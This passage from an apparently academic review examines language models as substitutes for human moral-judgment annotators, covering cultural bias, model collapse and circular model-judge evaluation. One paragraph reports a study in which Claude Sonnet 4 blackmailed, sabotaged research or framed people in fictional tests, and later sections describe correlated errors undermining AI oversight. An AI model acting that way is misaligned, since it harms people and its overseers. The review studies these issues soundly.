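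Some of the improvement in the scenario test could come from a change of question. The prompt for repeated sampling asked the model how ethical an action was, without mentioning people, while the other prompts asked how a sample of people would rate it. The survey test largely resolves this worry, because its repeated prompt told the model to answer as one randomly selected participant, and repeated sampling still did worst by a wide margin.

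A bell curve is a poor fit for the items that matter most in a moral dataset. The five ratings of Dana's lie have a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 2.1. A curve built from those two numbers puts about 42% of the answers on 3 and 4, which nobody chose, so it makes two opposed groups look like many undecided people. Expanded moments could in principle describe two groups, but it did worse than the bell curve on average. For contested items, a model that can reliably produce proportions is the better choice, and GPT-5's success with them suggests that newer models can.

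Even GPT-5's best result misplaces about a quarter of the answers, though part of that error is chance variation in the human sample. GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation had a correlation of 0.53 with the real values. That is high enough to identify scenarios likely to divide people, but too low to replace a count of how many people dissent.

The models were mostly less confident where people disagreed more, and this held for all three models that reported confidence on the scenarios. Their confidence was a poor guide to error, for both averages and whole distributions. GPT-5 was more confident when its proportions were closer to people's (a correlation of −0.39 between confidence and TVD), but GPT-3.5 was more confident when its proportions were further off (0.28). Researchers may therefore be able to use low confidence to identify contested items, but high confidence is little evidence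 that a prediction is right.

Fetzer describes a related loss. When choosing who should receive a donated kidney, models showed little of the indecision that people express. Replacing human annotators with models removes "not sure" answers as well as dissenting ones.

### Simulating individual respondents

Persona prompting is meant to predict who holds which view, as well as how much answers vary. Dillion and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 the sex, age, country, education, employment, religion and urban or rural home of 500 real survey participants from each country. The model answered the 36 questions as each participant, and the researchers compared about 547,000 of its answers with the participants' own.

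The correlation was 0.28, which means the simulated answers accounted for about 8% of the variation in the real ones. This low figure may not reflect a weakness in the model, because seven facts about a person can't reveal much of what she thinks about family life, and people with identical profiles disagree. A fairer test would compare the model with a statistical formula fitted to the same seven facts. Whatever the cause, the match is too weak to justify storing the output as the opinion of a particular sort of person.

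When the researchers asked Llama directly for each country's average answers, it did best on India and South Africa, but both were among its worst five countries when it simulated individuals. One likely reason is that people in those countries disagree more with one another, which makes individuals harder to predict but not the average.

Even the models' country averages matched the real ones far less closely here than for the moral scenarios, probably because questions about family life include fewer obvious cases. The correlation was 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for Llama. The models could not have memorized these results, because the researchers chose survey data published after both models' training had ended. But the models may well have learned from earlier rounds, since this was the fifth round of the same survey module.

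### Similar verdicts, different motives

People who agree on a verdict can still see the act differently. Wu and Dreher tested whether models reproduce how people see an act, using a published German study of whistleblowing. In the story, Dr Schmitt bills a health insurer for treatments that never took place. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either says nothing or tells the hospital's compliance department, an outside regulator or a national newspaper. Each participant read one of the four versions and rated Dr Bauer from 1 to 6 on 16 character traits and on 12 items about motives, three each for duty, wanting to help others, self-interest and hostility towards a colleague.

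The human answers came from two samples. In the first, 125 people recruited through a university mailing list and a psychology magazine's website read the story as a recent event in their own team. In the second, 742 members of an online panel read it as an event they had heard about some time afterwards. For each sample, Wu and Dreher had five models answer as 200 simulated people per version, with the same mix of ages, genders and students as the sample.

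Most models ranked the four versions on moral character much as people did, rating silence worst, and their averages correlated between 0.90 and 0.95 with those of the first sample. But each correlation rests on only four averages, so it can easily be inflated. Llama 3.1's correlation was 0.92 even though it rated silence (4.09) and going to the newspaper (4.08) almost identically.

The results for motives were different. The table shows how many scale points each rating rose or fell when Dr Bauer disclosed the fraud in any way instead of keeping quiet. The human figures come from the first sample.

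| Rating | People | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | +1.23 | +2.27 | +2.61 | +2.21 | +1.12 | +0.62 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +3.62 | +3.93 | +4.95 | +1.74 | +0.62 |
| Helping others | −0.01 | +2.60 | +3.52 | +2.15 | +1.74 | +0.65 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −0.73 | −3.07 | −2.76 | −1.06 | −0.31 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.15 | −0.38 | +0.49 | −0.20 | +0.26 |

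People thought better of Dr Bauer for speaking up, mainly saw it as a matter of duty, and also suspected more hostility. They didn't think disclosure showed a greater wish to help, whereas all five models rated that motive higher when Dr Bauer disclosed. The human figure is uncertain because it comes from 125 people. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.50 to 0.48, so Llama's +0.65 is just outside it and the other four models' figures are well outside it.

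No sensible rescaling of the models' ratings would remove these differences, because it wouldn't turn a rise of two or three points into no change, or DeepSeek's fall in hostility into the rise that people reported.

The relationships between ratings also differed. People who saw hostility in Dr Bauer's motives thought less of his or her character, and this link was significantly weaker in four of the five models. This result is less certain than the one in the table, because all three duty items got the top score in 45% to 71% of responses, depending on the model, and ratings clustered at the end of a scale can distort such links. But it fits a pattern that Wu and Dreher cite from a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments. Models reproduced simple effects more reliably than interactions, where one factor changes the influence of another.

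The second human sample rated duty 0.34 points lower than the first, while the ratings from models given the matching story and personas changed by only −0.06 to 0.07. The two human samples differed in how they heard of the fraud, how they were recruited and their average age (34 versus 49), so the cause of the human difference is unknown. The small change in the models' ratings is easier to interpret, because changing a persona's age by the 16 years that separated the samples moved their ratings by at most 0.22 points.

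These findings come from one story in one language, and Wu and Dreher did not preregister their analyses. Still, they show that people can approve of an act and distrust the person who did it. If a dataset records only whether Dr Bauer acted rightly, little would be lost by having a model fill it in. If it also records why people approve, as Social Chemistry 101 does through its rules of thumb, the model's answers would make people's view of whistleblowers look kinder than it is, and a model trained on that dataset might never learn about the distrust.

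### Whose average

An average also depends on whose answers go into it. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2026) tested whether language models can accurately report what people in different countries value. The study used a questionnaire that 90,802 people in 48 countries had answered, covering six values: care, equality, proportionality (rewards according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers weighted the answers to match each country's population by age and sex. They then asked several versions of GPT, up to GPT-4o, how the average person in each country would answer on the same five-point scale, asking each question ten times.

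Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, explains how they summarised the errors. They treated a country's six averages as a point in six-dimensional space and measured the straight-line distance to the model's estimate:

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{6}(m_k - h_k)^2}$$

Here $m_k$ is the model's estimate for value $k$ and $h_k$ is the human average. A model that was half a point off on all six values would have a distance of about 1.2. The distances were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

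The models overestimated how much moral values matter overall to people in the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it for people in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They generally put care too high and purity too low. The study also tested models from Meta and Google. It also used a second theory of morality with data from 63 countries, and the estimates for non-Western populations were again far off.

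An alternative explanation is that people in some countries choose higher numbers on any rating scale. A model that missed this habit would seem to underestimate every value there. That could account for part of the overall gap, but not for errors that differ from one value to another. Even if this explanation is right, the model's numbers would still be wrong for anyone who wants to use them in place of the survey.

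Other comparisons have had similar results. In *EvalMORAAL* (2025), 20 models' moral ratings correlated 0.82 on average with survey answers from Western regions and 0.61 with answers from other regions. Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, gave several models a moral questionnaire for 19 cultural contexts and found that the models' answers understated the differences between those contexts.

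Prompting models in the local language has not solved the problem. Zewail's team surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries, prompted the models in languages such as Arabic and Urdu, and found the same underestimates. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found that a model's moral evaluations changed with the language of the prompt but did not reproduce the differences between countries. Naming the country in the prompt works somewhat better. An evaluation cited in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) found that it reduced bias for 71% to 81% of 107 countries.

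Model ratings are not necessarily reliable for Western countries, and a researcher can't tell from a country's location how well a given model will do there. In the family-values survey, GPT-4.1's five worst countries were Denmark, France, Greece, Taiwan and Japan, and Llama did better on India than on the United States. These models are newer than most that Zewail and colleagues tested, and the questions were different.

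Human datasets have gaps too. The crowdworkers behind the datasets of 2020 did not represent Moroccans, so replacing them with a model that gets Morocco wrong loses no information about Moroccan views. The danger is that the gap becomes harder to notice, because a model will generate a thousand Moroccan answers on request, while a dataset of American crowdworkers obviously lacks them.

### Prediction and testimony

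Some critics object to replacing annotators with models even when the models' ratings are accurate. An annotator's answer is a kind of testimony because it reports her own view, while a model's output isn't testimony from anyone in the population it stands for. *AI Language Models Cannot Replace Human Research Participants* (Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2023), a reply to the original study of 464 scenarios, argues that human subjects remain indispensable to moral psychology. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (Lin, 2025) includes the fallacies of treating a model as the average human and taking a match between model and human outputs as an explanation of human thinking. *Artificial Intelligence and Illusions of Understanding in Scientific Research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) warns of an "illusion of objectivity", the belief that an AI tool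 has no standpoint or can represent all standpoints.

The best reply accepts most of this objection. Pollsters estimate opinion in a single constituency from a national survey and census figures, and nobody mistakes the estimate for what the constituents themselves said. It is a measurement, which people trust to the extent that such estimates have matched real results. A model's estimate of how Americans would rate Dana's lie can be treated the same way. Dillion and colleagues now use models like this, and they say that good estimates for a population are not predictions of what individuals think.

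A bolder defence is that models can, to some extent, represent people. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* reports the view that a model is a "distilled form of crowdsourcing" because so many people contributed to its training text. But that text heavily overrepresents people who post every day and omits those who never write online. Developers then train the model further to make it polite and careful. According to Dolan, Mohammad Atari, one of the *PNAS* study's authors, suspects that this further training contributes to the errors on non-Western values.

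So the reply works only when someone has checked the model against people, and the check has to fit the claim.

| Claim based on model ratings | Human evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| People will think A is worse than B | Ratings of similar pairs |
| People are divided about this item | The full spread of answers to similar items |
| People approve because they see a wish to help | Ratings of motives as well as verdicts |
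| People in Morocco think this is wrong | Answers from Moroccans |
| The public has told us this is wrong | The public's own answers to this question |

The first two claims require only prediction, and they cover most of the work of preparing a study, such as choosing scenarios or finding the ones likely to split opinion. An error at this stage wastes some money and usually shows up once people answer. The claims in the middle rows require more than prediction, and current evidence gives little reason to accept them without new human data.

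Even perfect accuracy would not support the last claim. A perfect forecast of a referendum would not justify cancelling it, because voting also gives people a say and the chance to change their minds before the day. A developer who says that a chatbot reflects public morality makes this kind of claim. Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that ChatGPT should reflect the "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". Somebody has to choose those weights, and a model's training text already gives some views more weight than others in ways that nobody would defend as fair.

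In UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail concludes that social scientists should not replace human participants with models. Her evidence supports this for claims about what a culture values. For narrower predictions, whether models can replace participants depends on the model and the population. A dataset's users can judge this only if its makers label the ratings as predictions and state which model produced them, which people they are meant to describe and how closely they matched those people's answers.

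## Training on moral judgments that models produced

Developers train a language model on a moral dataset by giving it an item, such as Dana's story, and adjusting the model to make the stored answer more probable. The procedure is the same whether a person or another model gave the answer, so a synthetic label can shape how the next model answers moral questions.

The form of the stored answer matters as well as its source. Suppose 70% of people would call an action wrong. The usual training objective, cross-entropy, gives the model a penalty of

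$$L = -\big[p \log q + (1-p)\log(1-q)\big]$$

where $p$ is the share of labels that say "wrong" and $q$ is the probability the model gives to "wrong". The penalty is smallest when $q = p$, so a model that trains on individual answers learns to say "wrong" about 70% of the time. After a majority vote only one label is left, $p$ is 1, and the same objective pushes $q$ towards 1. The model then has no record of the 30%. This happens with human labels too, but there a researcher can go back to the individual answers if somebody kept them. A researcher who asked a model for one verdict per item has nothing to go back to.

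### A small model trained on GPT-4's answers

Sorensen and colleagues trained Kaleido on ValuePrism, a dataset of values, rights and duties that GPT-4 listed for everyday situations. They trained five sizes of the model, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Kaleido generates values, rights and duties relevant to a situation, scores the relevance of each, labels whether it supports or opposes the action, and explains the connection. To produce a list, the system generates 100 candidates, drops those with low relevance scores and removes near-duplicates.

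For each of 200 situations, two crowdworkers compared Kaleido's lists with GPT-4's. The table shows how often they favoured Kaleido. GPT-4's lists averaged 7.0 entries.

| Version of Kaleido | Better overall | Better coverage | More accurate | Entries per list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 billion parameters | 58.3% | 71.1% | 62.5% | 8.3 |
| 3 billion | 55.5% | 65.1% | 58.9% | 8.2 |
| 3 billion, set to write long lists | 58.0% | 86.1% | 69.0% | 11.1 |
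| 3 billion, set to write short lists | 39.0% | 27.4% | 32.4% | 5.0 |
| 60 million | 32.0% | 53.0% | 37.1% | 8.5 |

Part of Kaleido's advantage is that people like longer lists. They even rated longer lists as more accurate, although every extra entry is another chance to be wrong. Length doesn't explain the whole advantage, since the smallest model produced longer lists than GPT-4 and people still preferred GPT-4's.

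On 700 separate entries, people accepted 94.8% of the largest Kaleido model's explanations and 92.6% of its labels of support or opposition, almost the same as GPT-4's 94.7% and 93.1%. Kaleido did worse at predicting relevance. Its scores correlated at only 0.25 to 0.31 with the share of people who thought an entry relevant, and larger models did no better. Sorensen and colleagues explain that the training taught Kaleido to predict whether GPT-4 would have listed the entry. They also warn that the data may be limited to majority groups' values. Comparing Kaleido with GPT-4 is a poor way to find such gaps, because Kaleido will probably also omit considerations that GPT-4 never listed.

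Still, synthetic training needn't erase disagreement. Kaleido's labels record considerations on both sides. When those considerations conflicted, researchers were more likely to have classed the situation as ambiguous, and crowdworkers were more likely to have marked it as controversial, even though Kaleido had not been trained to predict ambiguity or controversy.

### Feedback guided by written principles

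Chatbot developers also use moral judgments in the form of comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two responses, a preference model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the chatbot to produce responses that the preference model scores highly. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used a language model instead of people to make the comparisons about harm.

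Their method has two stages. In the first, a model answers prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, criticises each answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. The researchers then fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model produces pairs of responses, and a feedback model chooses the less harmful one according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. One principle favours the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The researchers train a preference model on 182,831 of these synthetic comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.

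Crowdworkers judged the resulting chatbot less harmful than one trained on human feedback about harm. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the researchers told these crowdworkers to prefer responses that explained a refusal over evasive ones. The other chatbot's human feedback was collected earlier, under instructions that had probably led people to reward evasion.

Bai and colleagues got much better results when they trained on the feedback model's probabilities than when they trained only on its choice. If the feedback model reasoned step by step first, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and training on them made the chatbot's responses more extreme. Restricting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked best. Too much training also produced harsh responses and stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

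An advantage of the method is that anyone can read its 16 principles, whereas nobody can take in tens of thousands of private human labels. But hard cases depend on how the feedback model applies a word like "ethical", which is much harder to inspect than the list.

Anthropic, where Bai and colleagues developed the method, now uses written principles more widely. In January 2026 it replaced its list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind its principles. Claude uses the document to write training material for future versions of Claude, including "rankings of possible responses".

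Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, measured the effect of training on model-written moral judgments. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced this only to 15%. Training on a dataset a tenth of that size, in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, reduced it to about 1%. Claude had written the dilemmas and the advice, then rewritten the advice to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution. Without that rewrite, the rate was 19%.

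This is good evidence that model-written moral advice can improve a model's conduct. It doesn't address disagreement, since a model could pass all these tests and still give everyone the same answer to a question like Dana's.

### From a slight majority to a strong preference

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, explain how training on comparisons can exaggerate a majority even when the data includes the minority's choices. In theory, the best solution to the usual RLHF objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer $y$ by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward $r(y)$:

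$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

The number $\beta$ is larger when developers let the model move further from its starting point. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer "wrong" or "not wrong" before training, 70% of people prefer "wrong", and the reward for "wrong" is higher by the logarithm of the odds of that preference, ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The trained model then answers "wrong" 70% of the time if $\beta = 1$, matching the human split, and about 99% of the time if $\beta = 5$.

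Dierking and colleagues then trained three models on everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as one that favours the individual and one that favours the group. In some runs, every training label favoured one side. In others, the researchers reversed 25% or 45% of the labels to imitate disagreement. When the labels were unanimous, the models soon chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions, including questions about work and family, topics left out of the training. They also became worse at answering from the other side when a prompt told them to. Usually they could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. Further training on that recognition task alone restored much of the ability.

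A majority vote across a varied moral dataset would rarely be this one-sided, and Dierking and colleagues say their setup isn't meant to describe deployed models. But their results suggest that a model trained only on majority verdicts could become less able to explain the minority's view, as well as less likely to mention it.

### Repeated rounds

More can disappear when one model's output trains a second model, whose output trains a third. The standard illustration uses a bell curve. Fit one to $n$ ratings, draw $n$ new ratings from it, fit another curve to those, and repeat. A sample's ratings lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true one, so the average squared distance from the sample average comes out a little too small. The expected variance after $k$ rounds is

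$$E[\sigma_k^2] = \sigma_0^2\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^k$$

| Ratings per round | Variance left after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 90% |

Statisticians often correct the bias by dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$, which keeps the expected variance constant. But Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that the spread in each sequence of models still shrinks to zero, over a number of rounds roughly proportional to $n$. The average variance stays constant in the meantime because a few sequences have a very wide spread. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the single sequence is what matters, because developers train one line of models and can't average over many.

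Suresh and colleagues also analyse yes-or-no answers, which are closer to moral verdicts. If 30% of the original labels are "not wrong" and each round samples new labels in the previous round's proportions, eventually only one answer remains. It is the majority answer in 70% of such sequences and the minority answer in 30%. With 1,000 labels per round, their formula gives the 30% view at least a 95% chance of surviving 100 rounds. A view that appears in only five of the 1,000 labels has about a 42% chance of vanishing within ten rounds.

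So chance alone shrinks a large minority slowly, while majority voting shrinks it much faster. Suppose a model answers in the same proportions as its training labels, and a researcher asks it about each item five times and stores the majority verdict. A 30% minority falls to 16% of the labels after one round, 3% after two and 0.04% after three, however large the dataset is. Storing only the model's most probable answer would remove the minority in one round.

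Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, showed a similar decline in actual language models. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned each new model on a dataset of the same size generated by the previous one, for nine generations. Perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts real text, started at 34 and rose by 20 to 28 points when no original text remained in the training data. The decline was minor when they kept a random 10% of the original text in each round. Rare material disappeared first, which they call early collapse. In late collapse, the output has little variety and no longer resembles the original.

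### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) gave the main reply in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. They objected that most earlier experiments discarded the old data after each round, whereas in practice new data is added to the old. They tested both approaches by training sequences of small language models on children's stories. Error on unseen stories rose when each model's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to it. The larger dataset did not explain the difference, because models still got worse when trained on an equally large dataset that was entirely synthetic.

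They also proved a version of this for simple linear models. Replacing the data adds the same amount of error in every round, so the total grows without limit. If data accumulates, round $i$ adds error in proportion to $1/i^2$, so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the error added in the first round.

Two details limit what this implies for moral labels. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment shows that keeping the original data helps, but not whether it matters that people wrote it. Stable average error can also hide the loss of rare features. In a test with pictures of faces, accumulation greatly slowed the decline, but the later models seemed to stop generating glasses and accessories.

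The voting example shows how a minority's share of the training labels could shrink even if researchers delete nothing. The table gives that share, assuming the labels start as individual human answers and every round adds an equal batch of model verdicts, each decided by five votes.

| Round | Model labels replace the old ones | Model labels accumulate beside them | Original human labels always make up half |
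|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 16% | 23% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.04% | 15% | 18% |
| 10 | practically 0% | 6% | 17% |

Accumulation keeps every human answer, but after ten rounds those answers are only one-eleventh of the data. Fixing their proportion of the data stops the decline, but at a level well below 30%. If the researcher stored the model's individual answers without taking a vote, the expected share would stay at 30% in all three columns.

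### Which condition holds in practice

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. They argue that a catastrophic decline is unlikely because developers of large models don't delete their old data. They expect models to lose some rare material, but can't say how much or how fast. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation experiments, so he is partly defending his own position, but the point about deletion is hard to dispute.

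*Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a less reassuring result, that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This is compatible with the accumulation result, because a model's error can stop falling without growing uncontrollably. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), even a model that learns only from synthetic data can avoid collapse if its sources are stable, for example if the model that generated the data itself learned from a stable source. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual advice, which is to keep including real human data in the training data.

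Schaeffer and colleagues' argument concerns the huge web collections that models are first trained on. Moral labels usually enter later, in small datasets that a single team builds, and these can easily contain no human labels. GPT-4 supplied all the considerations in Kaleido's training data, and a model made all the comparisons about harm in Constitutional AI. Neither project repeated the process over many rounds. A written constitution may also be a stable source because its text stays the same from one model to the next, though the model's interpretation of it could still drift.

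### Judgments about papers, and an untested inference

No study appears to have measured this loss over repeated rounds of moral judgments. The claim that minority moral views would gradually disappear over such rounds is an inference from the mathematics, from experiments on text and images, and from a few studies of other kinds of judgment.

The closest of those is *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026), which tested models that review scientific papers. Training on AI-written reviews made their judgments more alike. In a second round with equal amounts of new synthetic data, models whose predecessors had also trained on AI reviews became more uniform than models without that history. But when the second round used only official reviews, the two groups' judgments were about equally varied, which suggests that fresh human judgments can restore much of the lost variety.

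Competent people often disagree in both reviewing and moral judgment, but reviewers share professional standards that people reading about Dana don't. The anecdotes in Scruples would allow a direct test because the dataset includes the count of every verdict. Researchers could train one model on the full counts and another on the majority verdicts, have each label the data for its successor, and check after every round how closely the predicted split matched the original one.

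## When models are scored against labels that models helped produce

If a language model helped produce a dataset's reference labels, a score against those labels partly measures how well models agree with each other, which makes the evaluation circular. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a paper on automatically scoring machine-written reports, warns that the system being tested and the method used to score it may accidentally share an underlying model or use similar prompts.

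### Own labels, related labels and influenced labels

The simplest case is a model scored against labels it wrote itself. The score then measures only the model's consistency. When Gilardi and colleagues ran ChatGPT twice over the same texts, 91% of the labels matched, so ChatGPT would have scored about 91% against its own labels no matter how many of them people rejected.

*Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on mathematics and language-understanding questions. Seven models each built a benchmark, and all seven took every test. The researchers divided each model's score by the group average, then compared the result with the same ratio on a human-made benchmark. The ratio was higher on a model's own benchmark by an average of 0.10 in mathematics and 0.06 in language. A model that makes a mistake in the answer key tends to repeat it when taking the test, and the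 gains were still 0.09 and 0.05 when the researchers kept the human questions and replaced only the labels with the model's own.

In other cases, a related model wrote the labels. The tested model may be a newer version of the labeller, or may have been trained on its output. The connection is harder to spot because the models' names differ and developers rarely publish their training data.

Finally, people may have chosen the labels after seeing a model's suggestions. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, this raised Llama's F1 score from 0.44 to 0.79, above the 0.62 it scored against GPT-4's labels.

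### How a ranking can reverse

Let $\lambda$ be the share of reference labels that came from another model, $h$ the tested model's agreement with people, and $m$ its agreement with the labelling model. If the model-written labels are spread at random over the items, the measured accuracy is

$$S = (1-\lambda)\,h + \lambda\,m$$

Suppose model A agrees with people on 80% of items and with the labelling model on 80%. Model B agrees with people on 75% and with the labelling model on 95%, perhaps because its developers trained it on the labelling model's output.

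| Share of labels from the labelling model | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 75% |
| 10% | 80% | 77% |
| 25% | 80% | 80% |
| 40% | 80% | 83% |
| 100% | 80% | 95% |

B overtakes A once the share passes 25%, although A is closer to people throughout. In general, the ranking reverses when

$$\lambda > \frac{h_A - h_B}{(h_A - h_B) + (m_B - m_A)}$$

which here is 5 / (5 + 15).

The *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) takes its reference answers from a language model and argues that errors in them "affect all models equally and therefore do not distort rankings". That would be true only if every tested model shared the labeller's errors equally often. The paper also looked for questions on which small models beat the strongest ones, since the small models might be repeating an error in the reference answer that the strongest had avoided. Fewer than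 0.1% of questions fit this pattern, but the check can't detect errors that the strongest models share with the labeller.

Using one labeller for every item also limits how well a model that agrees with people can score. If the labeller agrees with people on 89% of items, a model that matched people perfectly would score 89%, while a near copy of the labeller would score close to 100%.

Small shares of model labels matter much less. With the same 15-point difference in agreement with the labeller, a 1% share can reverse a true lead of only about 0.15 points, an 8% share a lead of 1.3 points, and a 34% share a lead of 7.7 points. A few crowdworkers who consult chatbots will therefore rarely change a ranking unless two models are nearly tied, but a researcher who has a model write a third of the labels could easily change one.

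Large differences between models should also survive scoring against model-made labels. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) advise in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* that a strong model can still reliably rank much weaker ones. Benchmark makers often reassure readers by reporting that rankings based on model labels correlate with rankings based on human ones. But *DoGMaTiQ* cites a warning that weak systems inflate such correlations because they are easy to tell from the rest. A high correlation may therefore be poor evidence that the best models are ranked correctly, which is what most readers want to know.

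### Models make the same mistakes

The reversal depends on $m$ being higher than $h$ for some models, so it matters how often models make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this using multiple-choice questions with known answers. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

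Pairs of models from the same company shared more errors than other pairs, but only by about two percentage points on the first leaderboard and seven on the second. More accurate models shared more errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. We therefore can't reliably tell from a model's name whether it is independent of the labeller.

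Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the labelling model, because some of their errors matched its own. It lowered the scores of more accurate models, which got no credit for correct answers to questions the labelling model got wrong.

Two accurate models will often agree because both are usually right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this with a measure called CAPA. It works like kappa, but it uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer and subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. Across 130 models, CAPA rose with ability, so stronger models made more similar mistakes.

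Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for those models' accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 51%. The study is correlational because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its ability.

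### Higher marks for related models' writing

If an answer is a one-word verdict on Dana, a judge model can score only the verdict. Moral advice and explanations also have a style, so a judge model can give related models higher scores for their style as well as their verdicts.

An early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare news summaries written by themselves, each other and people. All three tended to rate their own summaries higher than the other models did. GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own text better also increased their preference for it, which suggested that recognition was part of the cause.

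Recognition can't be the whole explanation, because judges also favour text they fail to recognise. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small "student" models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, then had the same three models judge the students against each other. For each pair of judges, they measured how far the win rate a judge gave its own student exceeded the average of the win rates both judges gave that student. If GPT-4o gave its student 60% and Gemini gave the same student 40%, the average would be 50% and the excess would be 20%, because 60 is 20% above 50. They then averaged the excesses for the two students.

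| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Average excess |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Answers from a model that had itself trained on the judge's output | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, similar generation | 8.9% |
| Same family, older generation | 2.8% |

These figures come from one pair of teachers, GPT-4o and Gemini, with Mistral-7B as the student. For GPT-4o and Llama, the excess was about zero with one student model and 1.7% with another. Every large excess involved Gemini, so the effect may depend heavily on which judges a researcher compares.

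The judges recognised their own students' answers no better than chance, but a small text classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove style roughly halved the excess for GPT-4o and Gemini, from 17.5% to 9.0%. Li and colleagues also found more leakage on questions without a single right answer, such as writing tasks, than on mathematics. Open-ended moral advice looks more like the writing tasks, although they didn't test it.

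When a model judge favors answers from its own family, it is hard to tell bias from accurate judgment, because those answers may deserve high marks. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 comparisons in which models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judged answers from the same four families. When they compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, the Qwen judge seemed strongly biased, at 16 percentage points, and the Yi judge seemed unbiased. But Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's were the worst, so this comparison mixed bias with answer quality.

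They therefore kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. Qwen's answers won 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three. Yi's won 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Both judges thus supported their own family's answers 7.6 points more than the other judges did. The gap was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama, and it didn't shrink when the researchers accounted for human preferences on a subset of the answers. Much of the gap was associated with familiarity, because judges could predict text from their own family more easily. The same comparison would work for moral labels, with a researcher scoring one model against several labellers and checking whether it scores unusually well against the one from its own family.

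A preference of this size can determine which model ranks first. Xu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each build a translation test and score all three models on it. Each model ranked first on its own test, and Claude ranked last on the other two.

### How far this applies to moral judgments

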